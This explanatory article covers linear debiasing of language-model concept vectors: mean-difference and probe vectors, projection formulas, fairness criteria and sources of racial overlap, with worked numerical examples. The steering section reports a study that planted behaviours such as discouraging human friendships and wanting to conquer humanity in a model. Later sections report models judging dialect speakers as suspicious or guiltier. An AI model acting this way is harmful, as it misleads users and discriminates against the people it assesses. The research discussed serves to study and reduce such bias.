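# Projecting protected attribute directions out of concept vectors: what linear debiasing of language model representations can and cannot guarantee

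## What are concept vectors, attribute directions and fairness criteria?

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that represents an idea, such as competence, toxicity or creditworthiness. Researchers and developers use it to measure how strongly a text expresses the idea and to push the model's output toward or away from it. A competence vector can also carry information about race or gender. A common remedy is to project the attribute out, which means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along a direction for race or gender. The effect of this subtraction depends on the geometry of the vectors and on how fairness is defined.

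The running example is an imagined recruiter with a pile of résumés and a language model whose internals she can read. She runs each résumé through the model, scores it on a "competence" vector, ranks the applicants by score and interviews those above a cut-off. She never enters an applicant's race, but she wants to know whether race still affects the ranking.

### Activations, directions and the dot product

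A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's numbers using those of other tokens, so "bank" can end up with different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. In current models it often has more than a thousand numbers (Braun, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). To get a single activation for a whole résumé, the recruiter can take the last token's list or average all the tokens' lists.

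A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of a thousand is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. The arithmetic is the same, so two numbers will do. Suppose résumé A has the activation (3, 1) and résumé B has (1, 2). A direction is also a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin, usually scaled to length 1. Let the competence vector be (0.8, 0.6). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

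Résumé A: 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0

Résumé B: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0

These are the two scores, and A ranks first. The dot product with an arrow of length 1 measures how far the activation extends along that arrow. An activation has a score on every direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input whose activation extends far along "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along "Matterhorn" too.

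The dot product also measures how much two directions overlap, and is zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Suppose that only the second number in an activation differs, on average, between two racial groups, so the direction for race is (0, 1). The competence vector's dot product with that direction is 0.6. An applicant whose second number is one unit higher therefore gains 0.6 points of "competence", whatever the reason for the difference.

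### How to extract a concept vector

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that express the concept minus the average over texts that express its absence or opposite. If texts by experts average (5, 4) and texts by novices average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the vector (0.8, 0.6) from the example.

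Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built almost exactly the vector that the recruiter needs. They wrote one set of sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, at a middle layer, as their "expertise" vector.

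The other standard recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart from the activations alone. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The concept vector is w scaled to length 1.

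Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that mean differences and probe weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of the same length and practitioners often treat them as interchangeable. A mean difference is a displacement between two points in the space, while probe weights are a rule for computing a number from a point. They therefore change differently when the units change. If the first entry of every activation is doubled, the mean difference (4, 3) becomes (8, 3), but a probe with weights (4, 3) must change to (2, 3) to give the same scores as before. Angles between the two kinds of vector therefore depend on the coordinates, and so does whether a concept vector is orthogonal to an attribute direction. Anyone who projects out an attribute is using the ordinary dot product, in the coordinates the model happens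 to use, to define orthogonality.

Neither method is clearly better in practice. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, counting how many more of 50 test prompts produced the desired behaviour with the vector added. The mean difference did better on three behaviours, tied on two and did worse on one. The gains ranged from 2% to 38% of prompts, which is modest for either method, and a difference of two percentage points is one prompt.

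Both a probe and a mean difference pick up any signal that separates the two sets of texts, including concepts that merely occur alongside the intended one. This weakness matters a great deal for the recruiter. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) points it out for models that combine images and text.

### Scoring and steering

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, call the two uses of a concept vector measurement and intervention. Measurement is the scoring that the recruiter does. Intervention, or steering, adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

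new activation = old activation + α × concept vector

A positive α strengthens the concept in the output and a negative α weakens it.

Fuentes and Mueller added and subtracted an expertise vector in a hiring task. They gave three small open models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender, and prompted for a yes or no on each candidate. The vector clearly affected the decisions. Gemma-2-2B's yes rate was 49.6% without steering, 74.6% when they added the vector, and 24.8% when they subtracted it. In Llama-3-8B, subtraction cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

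A vector that steers a model well may still score candidates badly. In the two Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher average expertise scores than rejected ones, but in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher. Fuentes and Mueller then built a second vector from résumés that did or did not fit the advertised job, and subtracting it lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 2.7%. So what "competence" means depends on the contrasting texts used to build the vector. A vector made from people's statements about their own expertise differs from one made from relevant work history, and the recruiter has to choose between them.

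### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear debiasing assumes that models represent ideas as directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and some place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The survey therefore proposes tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. The recruiter could claim, for example, that her model, at her chosen layer, encodes competence along a line across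 résumés like the ones in her pile.

The weak version has a good deal of support. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a study in the journal *Science* in which researchers searched several large models for 512 concepts, from fear of marriage to the persona of Ada Lovelace. For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they trained an algorithm on the model's representations of 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones, then used the patterns it found to strengthen or weaken the concept in the model's answers. On the theoretical side, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that with linear storage and linear readout, the number of features a model can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

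A space with d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must let some of their directions overlap. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute the instability of steering to this overlap. On their account, the same vector can bring out a concept in one text and fail to in another, and nobody can fully predict from the vector alone which will happen. Braun, who studied 36 behaviours in an older chat model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, found steering more reliable when the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions and when the two sets of examples lay well apart along the vector.

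Another limit, which Karlekar and colleagues stress, is that a direction learned from one style of prompt or one dataset often fails on another. The direction may have captured something that merely correlated with the concept in the original texts, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new setting. A competence vector made from chatty first-person sentences could fail on résumés for either reason.

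Lee and colleagues observe that the main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, whereas probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. They add that a successful probe shows only that one can read a feature from the activations. Determining whether the model uses that feature to produce its answer requires an intervention.

### Protected attributes and attribute directions

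A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that decisions should not depend on. Which characteristics to protect is a legal and moral choice that comes before any mathematics. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes this choice as given in each problem.

An attribute direction is a direction in activation space estimated to represent a protected attribute. The methods for estimating it are the same as those above, but they use different texts. One method subtracts the average activation for one group from the average for the other, and another takes the weights of a probe that predicts group membership. With more than two groups, there is more than one such difference, so the attribute may need a set of directions.

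A language model may have more than one gender direction, although the phrase "the gender direction" implies a single one. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of gender in language models, one on word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other on gender bias in sentences, such as a sentence about asking a nurse a question. A direction that captures gender in the word pairs need not capture the gender bias in the sentences. The same problem arises with race, because a text can contain explicit mentions of a person's race or indirect clues such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood.

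Fuentes and Mueller tested whether an expertise score changes with such information. They appended a sentence like "For reference, I'm a woman" to work-related questions and changed only the group. Expertise scores from Gemma-2-2B's activations were higher for users described as White or Black than for those described as Hispanic or Asian, while scores from Gemma-2-9B were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The paper describes the gender and race differences as not significant, so these orderings are weak evidence about which groups gain or lose.

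### Four criteria of fairness

The recruiter's cut-off turns a score into a yes/no decision, and a fairness criterion can apply to the score or the decision. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives an example in which twenty men and ten women apply for a job, and ten of the men and six of the women are good matches. Suppose the recruiter invites five of the well-matched men, three of the well-matched women and nobody else.

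Statistical parity means that average outcomes are equal across groups. For decisions, this means equal invitation rates, and for scores, it means equal average scores. The recruiter invites 25% of the men and 30% of the women, so she misses exact parity. Her lower rate is 83% of the higher one, so she would still pass the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that sets the minimum for this ratio at 80%.

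The criterion of equal true positive rates requires that qualified people have the same chance of being accepted in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named it "equal opportunity". The recruiter invites five of ten well-matched men and three of six well-matched women. Both rates are 50%, so the true positive rate gap is zero, and the eight invitations meet this criterion even though they miss exact statistical parity.

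Equal treatment of counterfactual pairs concerns individual texts. The recruiter takes one résumé, changes only the name so that it suggests a different race or gender, and checks that the score or decision stays the same. The result also depends on which marker of group membership is changed, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. The stricter counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership, such as where they grew up, had changed too.

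Unawareness requires only that the decision-maker not use the attribute. The recruiter already meets this criterion because she never enters anyone's race. Hardt and colleagues call it ineffective because other features, known as proxies, usually predict the attribute. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) gives the example of a women's coding bootcamp in a job history, which reveals gender even if the application form has no field for it.

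Language models are very good at inferring protected attributes from proxies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added markers such as languages, hobbies and extracurricular activities to anonymised résumés, then tested whether several models could infer the applicants' ethnicity and gender. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Without the markers, the score for gender was 0.472. The markers were chosen to signal group membership, so real résumés may reveal less. But if the recruiter's applicants list details of this kind, deleting their names will not keep race out of the activations she scores with her competence vector.

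## How is an attribute direction projected out of a concept vector?

Since deleting names leaves race in the activations, the recruiter can try editing the competence vector instead. In the two-number example, that vector was (0.8, 0.6) and race affected only the second number, so she could set the second entry to zero. The new vector, (0.8, 0), gives the same score to any two applicants who differ only in the second number. Real attribute directions are usually spread across many entries, so removing one takes a short formula.

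### The formula

Let c be the concept vector and a the attribute direction. The edited vector is

c′ = c − (c·a / a·a) a

The fraction measures how much of a is in c, and the formula subtracts that much of a from c. Dividing by a·a, the squared length of a, makes the result depend only on a's direction, not its length. Karlekar and colleagues use the same division when they subtract a concept's general direction from a direction fitted to one context.

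Take a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (1, 1, 1):

c·a = 0.6 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.4

a·a = 0.36 + 0.64 + 0 = 1

c′ = (1, 1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.16, −0.12, 1)

The dot product c′·a is 0.096 − 0.096 + 0 = 0, so the edited vector c′ is orthogonal to the attribute direction a. Of all the vectors orthogonal to a, it is the closest to the original c. The second entry has changed sign, so a higher second number now slightly lowers an applicant's score instead of raising it. A step along a raises the first two numbers together, and it no longer changes the score because the small gain from the first number cancels the small loss from the second.

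The squared length of the vector falls from 3 to 1.04. How much a projection removes depends only on the cosine of the angle between c and a, which is their dot product divided by both lengths:

squared length of c′ = squared length of c × (1 − cosine²)

Here the cosine is 1.4 / √3, or about 0.81, so c′ keeps 59% of the original length. It also points 54 degrees away from c, so the recruiter would be ranking people on a substantially different quantity. A cosine of 0.5 would remove only 13% of the length, and a cosine of 0.1 only half a percent.

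*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a mild case in a language model. A vector meant to make the model write analogies also contained part of the output direction for the word "Imagine", and at high strengths the model repeated that word endlessly. Projecting out the directions of the troublesome words stopped the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1–5%, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.14 to 0.31 between the vector and the removed component. At ordinary strengths the projection made little difference.

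Overlaps can be much larger. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, and found a cosine of 0.83 between a vector for hair colour and the vector for a prompt about men. Projecting out that prompt's vector would leave the hair-colour vector with 56% of its length. The same hair-colour vector had a cosine of 0.78 with the prompt for women, so most of the overlap probably comes from what all such captions share rather than from gender.

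Many people rescale c′ to length 1 afterwards. This multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same, but any fixed cut-off has to be multiplied by that number too. Rescaling cannot restore what the projection removed. If the cosine between the concept vector and the attribute direction was 0.99, only 14% of the concept vector's length is left, and rescaling makes that remainder, including any estimation error in it, about seven times larger.

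### Editing the vector or editing the activations

The recruiter could also leave c alone and remove a from every applicant's activation. For scoring, the two edits are equivalent. Suppose an applicant's activation is x = (2, 1, 3). With the original vector the score is 6, and with the edited vector it is

c′·x = 0.32 − 0.12 + 3 = 3.2

If she edits the activation instead, the new activation is (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), because x·a = 2. Its dot product with the unedited c is again 3.2.

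Written out in full, either score is

c·x − (c·a)(x·a) / (a·a)

and swapping c and x in this expression changes nothing. In matrix form, projecting out a means multiplying by

P = I − aaᵀ / (aᵀa)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. In the example P has the rows (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It equals its own transpose, and therefore (Pc)·x = c·(Px) for every c and x.

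This saves work because the recruiter can edit one vector rather than ten thousand activations. Chuang and colleagues do the same in CLIP, editing the text vectors that serve as classifiers and leaving the image activations unchanged. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) instead project one concept out of the activations of image models, then check how well the vectors for other concepts still detect their targets. Because they score with dot products, projecting the concept out of those vectors would have given the same result.

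The two edits are not equivalent if the score is a cosine, because a cosine also divides by the activation's length. In the example, editing the activation reduces that length from √14 to √10, while editing the vector leaves it at √14. The reduction differs between applicants, so the two edits can produce different rankings.

It also needs adjusting for an oblique projection. The projection above is orthogonal, which means that it subtracts along the same direction that it measures. An oblique projection measures along one direction, w, and subtracts along another, u:

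Px = x − (w·x / w·u) u

With w = (1, 0, 0) and u = (1, 1, 0), P maps the activation (2, 1, 3) to (0, −1, 3), whose score on c = (1, 1, 1) is 2. Applying P to c instead gives (0, 0, 1), and the original activation's score on that vector is 3. The correct edited vector is Pᵀc = (−1, 1, 1), which gives 2, because c·(Px) = (Pᵀc)·x for any matrix P. For an orthogonal projection, the transpose makes no difference because P = Pᵀ. It matters in practice because some methods of concept erasure (editing activations so that a chosen family of classifiers can no longer predict a concept), including LEACE, generally use oblique projections.

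### Removing several attributes

The recruiter may want to remove both race and gender, or several directions for race. The obvious approach is to apply the formula once for each, and it fails whenever the directions overlap. Let a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (1, 1, 1):

After removing a₁: (0, 1, 1)

After then removing a₂: (−0.48, 0.36, 1)

The result is orthogonal to a₂, but its dot product with a₁ is −0.48 because subtracting a multiple of a₂ put some of a₁ back with the opposite sign. Reversing the order gives (0, −0.12, 1), which is orthogonal to a₁ but not to a₂. An auditor who checked only the attribute removed last would miss the remaining component along the other attribute.

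Joint removal avoids this. Put the attribute directions side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and use

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Chuang and colleagues give this formula for their classifiers. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between the columns. In the example it yields weights of 0.25 for a₁ and 1.25 for a₂, so that

c′ = (1, 1, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 0, 0) − 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

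This vector is orthogonal to both directions and to every linear combination of them. Making the attribute directions orthogonal to each other first and then removing them one by one gives the same result. Repeatedly removing a₁ and a₂ in turn also converges to this vector, since each further round shrinks the leftover component to 36% of its previous size.

The inverse exists only if no column is a linear combination of the others. Three racial groups give three pairwise mean differences, but each is the sum or difference of the other two, so the recruiter should keep only two.

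Shou and Guan (2026) applied joint removal to language models in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*. To study jealousy, they wanted a vector for "the other person is superior" that did not also contain "this domain matters to me", so they subtracted the confounding vectors together and rescaled the remainder to length 1.

Removing more directions usually removes more of the concept as well. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making all the personality vectors orthogonal substantially weakened steering, so the researchers did it only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. A developer who wants to control two overlapping traits rather than delete one can instead change coordinates so that each trait gets its own axis, as Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues do in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). The developer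 can then move an activation along either axis without changing its position on the other, and the order of the moves does not matter.

### Why steering is different

In scoring, the dot product is the end of the calculation. In steering, the developer adds a multiple of c′ to the activations and the model goes on computing. Let x and y be the activations of two applicants. After steering, their difference is

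(x + αc′) − (y + αc′) = x − y

Adding one vector to everyone's activations also leaves the difference between two groups' averages at that layer unchanged, whether or not the vector has been projected. Adding αc moves every applicant by 1.4α along the race direction, because c·a = 1.4, and adding the projected vector αc′ instead avoids this shift. Any racial information that was already in the activations stays there for later layers to use.

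Removing that information along a requires subtracting a different amount from each activation, equal to its own component along a. Ogasawara and colleagues contrast ordinary steering, which pushes all activations equally, with their method, which sets each one to a chosen position along the vector. Projecting a out of the activations sets each activation's position along a to zero. *Representation Surgery* (2024) covers a more general family of edits, which can make the groups' averages equal.

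Later layers can also change the effect of the added vector. Suppose a unit in the next layer sums its three inputs and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 4, or zero if it does not. Applicant A has the activation (2, 1, 1.5) and applicant B has (1, 1, 1.5), so the unit's outputs are 0.5 and 0. Adding c′ raises both sums by 1.04, so the outputs become 1.54 and 0.54. The gap between the applicants' outputs doubles from 0.5 to 1, although their difference along a at the first layer stays at 0.6.

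A layer's weights may also map c′ itself onto the direction that represents race in a later layer. Orthogonality at one layer does not imply orthogonality at the next. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

Braun states the usual view that two features can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives this view some theoretical support by proving that nearly orthogonal features limit the distortion from an intervention, assuming activations are linear sums of feature directions. Some experiments also fit this view. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of about 0.6, and steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, but by less.

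Orthogonality does not rule out side effects, however. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour, used the formula above to project the friendship direction out of the rubber-duck vector, and steered the model with the result. They did the same for the other two characters.

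| Steered behaviour | Behaviour projected out | Its highest rate with the original vector | Its highest rate with the projected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Rubber-duck explanations | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is the best result across all the layers and steering strengths that Hahm and colleagues tried, with ten questions per setting, so a difference of ten points is one answer. The appearance of the second behaviour is much harder to attribute to chance, because it never occurred without steering, and the original kind of vector never produced it in a copy of the model that had not been trained on the documents. Hahm and colleagues planted these links deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often a projected competence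 vector would bring race back. But if a model has learned to associate two things, steering it toward one can evidently bring out the other, even when the extracted directions do not overlap.

### From word embeddings to language models

The operation became well known through word embeddings, which predate today's language models and give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", which is why such embeddings can solve analogies. It also gives roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

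"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) computes the difference between the word vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and uses the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among these differences as the gender direction. Across 327 occupation words, the cosine with this direction averaged 0.08 in absolute value. Projecting out the direction shortens a word vector with a cosine of that size by only 0.3%, so even quite offensive analogies can result from a small overlap with the gender direction.

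Their main method has two steps after finding the direction:

- Neutralise: subtract the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition, and rescale the word to length 1. "Nurse" changes and "queen" does not.
- Equalise: take pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace the parts of both that lie outside the gender direction with their average, and make their gender parts equal and opposite.

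Equalising is necessary because the two words in a pair can differ in more than the gender direction. For example, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralising "babysit" alone may not fix that. After equalising, the two words differ only along the gender direction, so any neutralised word is equally close to both. But equalising also removes useful distinctions, such as the normal use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb in phrases like "to grandfather a regulation".

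Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotypes before the edit, and 6% after it. This test favors the method, though, because "she" and "he" were among the pairs that defined the removed direction. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogy. Bolukbasi and colleagues also projected occupations onto a "minorities minus whites" direction and found "lawyer" and "legislator" near one end and "butler" and "footballer" near the other, but they left the removal of racial bias to future work. They credit a 2015 blog post by Ben Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler version of the method, which removed one gender dimension for each word pair.

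The recruiter's edit is the neutralise step applied to a competence vector instead of the vector for the word "nurse". It has no equalise step because she does not change the applicants' activations.

Researchers soon extended the method to models that represent whole sentences. They put gendered words into template sentences, found the main directions of variation in the representations, and subtracted them. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) reports less bias on most tests for two such models, BERT and ELMo. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) cautions that the usual association test for sentences may not measure bias adequately, so lower scores on it are weak evidence of less bias.

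*The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) projected a gender direction out of BERT's input embeddings, before any of the layers that take context into account. The bias was measured on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Projecting the direction out only at test time was ineffective, but doing so during fine-tuning as well reduced the bias, presumably because the later layers were then trained on the task without that input.

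*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package for fairness methods, cites projection as a standard example of debiasing. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) applies it to eight chat models, subtracting each text's own gender component from the activations at one layer while the model runs. The paper's bias score measures how strongly a model favours feminine or masculine words when asked which gender a sentence implies. The score fell in all eight models, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B.

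On a second task, filling in pronouns with Qwen-1.8B, the subtraction worked poorly until the researchers shifted the activations by the average for the new texts. Projection sets the position along the gender direction to zero, which may not be neutral for a given set of texts. The recruiter can ignore this when she ranks résumés, because a different zero point would change every score by the same amount. However, the later layers of a running model may respond quite differently if the zero point changes.

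## Why does race get into a concept vector that was never meant to contain it?

The recruiter's competence vector overlapped with the race direction, although she never meant to include race. One possible cause is her choice of example texts. If the competent and incompetent examples come from different mixes of people, the vector also captures the differences between those groups. Another possible cause is pretraining, the model's initial training on a vast body of text, in which race is correlated with certain jobs, places and ways of writing. She can fix her examples, but what the model learned in pretraining would still affect the vector.

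### Unbalanced examples

A simple model of activations shows how much race gets in:

x = m + y·u + z·r + noise

Here x is the activation for a text, and m is a baseline that all texts share. The number y is 1 if the text expresses competence and 0 if it does not, and u is what competence adds to the activation. We consider only two groups, so z is 1 if the writer is Black and 0 if the writer is White, and r is what race adds. The noise covers everything else and averages zero over each set of texts.

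Averaging each set and subtracting gives the concept vector:

average of competent texts = m + u + P(z=1 | y=1)·r

average of other texts = m + P(z=1 | y=0)·r

mean difference = u + [P(z=1 | y=1) − P(z=1 | y=0)]·r

P(z=1 | y=1) is the share of Black writers among the competent texts, and P(z=1 | y=0) is their share among the others. Subtracting the means always cancels the baseline, but it cancels the race term only if the two shares are equal. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the mean difference is u + 0.2·r.

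Let u = (2, 0) and r = (0, 3), so that competence and race are orthogonal in the model. The recruiter's vector is then (2, 0.6). Competence raises a text's score by 2 × 2 = 4 points, and having a Black writer raises it by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. If the shares were reversed, the vector would be (2, −0.6) and a text by a Black writer would lose 1.8 points.

The effect grows with the square of r's length, because r is part of both the concept vector and the applicant's activation. If r were (0, 6), the same imbalance would be worth 7.2 points, more than competence is. A modest imbalance can therefore do a lot of harm in a model that represents race strongly.

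Balancing the examples removes the term. The two sets need the same share of Black writers, whether that share is 5% or 50%. The recruiter could drop texts, weight them, or compute the mean difference separately among Black and White writers and average the two results, but each method requires knowing the writers' race. Random sampling helps only if the sets are large. With 50 texts in each set, drawn from a pool in which 20% of the writers are Black, the two shares will typically differ by about eight percentage points by chance. The imbalance can also come from the labels, if whoever marked the texts as competent favoured one group.

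A linear probe has the same problem. Suppose each set has 100 texts. Of the 40 texts by Black writers, 30 (75%) are competent, compared with 70 (44%) of the 160 by White writers. Race helps predict the label in these data, so training will generally give it some weight.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this kind of contamination when they trained probes to read a chatbot user's characteristics. They generated the training conversations by having two language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then had GPT-4 look for characteristics they had not asked for, such as too many men in conversations about luxury cars, and it found few. But they dropped their non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated non-binary gender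 with sexual orientation.

In the additive model, competence shifts the activation by the same u whoever the writer is. If the actual shift differs by race, a balanced set gives a weighted average of the groups' shifts, which may fit neither group well.

### Overlap from pretraining

Now suppose the examples are balanced, so the mean difference is exactly u. Race can still affect the scores if u and r overlap in the model. Let r = (0, 3) as before, but u = (2, 0.6). The recruiter again gets the vector (2, 0.6), and a Black writer again gains 1.8 points.

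She cannot tell from the vector alone which of the two happened, but she can compute the mean difference among writers of a single race. In the unbalanced case this gives (2, 0), because race is constant within the group and cancels out of the difference. In the overlapping case it gives (2, 0.6) again, and better examples would not help, because the overlap is part of how the model represents competence.

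Pretraining can make a concept vector overlap with the direction for race because it teaches a model to predict the next token, and words that appear in similar contexts call for similar predictions. If the training text mentions one racial group more often alongside crime or low-paid work, the directions for those concepts can overlap with the direction for race. Frequent co-occurrence is enough to cause this, even if no text states the association as a claim.

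Researchers first measured this in word embeddings. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test of implicit associations. They scored each word by its average cosine similarity to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, minus its average cosine similarity to another, such as unpleasant ones. Names common among White Americans were more strongly associated with pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave another example in the same period with the occupations along their "minorities minus whites" direction.

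### Dialect prejudice in language models

Researchers later found racial associations in language models even when the text contained no names and no mention of race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, they paired "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They placed each version in prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to different adjectives as the next word. The two versions mean the same thing, so a systematic difference must come from the dialect. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because topics also vary with dialect.

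They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4's top adjectives for writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt asked directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The more features of the dialect a text had, the stronger the stereotypes were.

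The dialect also changed the models' hypothetical decisions:

- **Jobs.** The models linked writers of African American English less strongly with occupations in general, and least with ones like professor, psychologist and economist. The strength of the link with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.
- **Convictions.** In imaginary trials for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English.
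- **Death sentences.** In imaginary murder cases, the rates were 27.7% and 22.8%.

The only evidence in each trial was a short text by the defendant, so the gap between the dialects matters, but the rates themselves mean little. The experiments measured word probabilities rather than directions in the activations, so they do not show how far a competence vector overlaps with a dialect direction. However, the models compute those probabilities from activations, so the activations must encode the dialect in a form that affects judgements of character.

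Hofmann and colleagues attribute language models' stereotypes about writers of African American English to pretraining on web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. They argue that developers filter out open racism and discourage it with human feedback, but do nothing comparable about dialect. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, fits this explanation. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for writers of the dialect did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and the study did not trace any stereotype to particular training texts.

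Filters also catch little when people exclude others without naming a group. *Exclusionary Language in Shared Rental Listings* (2026) found that advertisers of shared housing rarely mention race, religion or disability directly. They write about "fit", lifestyle and compatibility, and use insider language and other coded signals. A model trained on such text could learn which people get which kind of answer, even if the text never names race.

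Stages other than pretraining may also contribute. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that performance gaps between standard American English and other dialects build up during tokenization, pretraining, later training and use, even though the models identified the paired texts as having the same meaning. Worse performance on a dialect is a different problem from prejudice against its speakers, but both can lower a competence score.

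Comparing African American English with standard American English leaves some doubt about what the models respond to, because the two differ in prestige as well as in their association with race. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their results, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji added two more varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety has more prestige, so a difference in how models respond to the two is hard to attribute to race.

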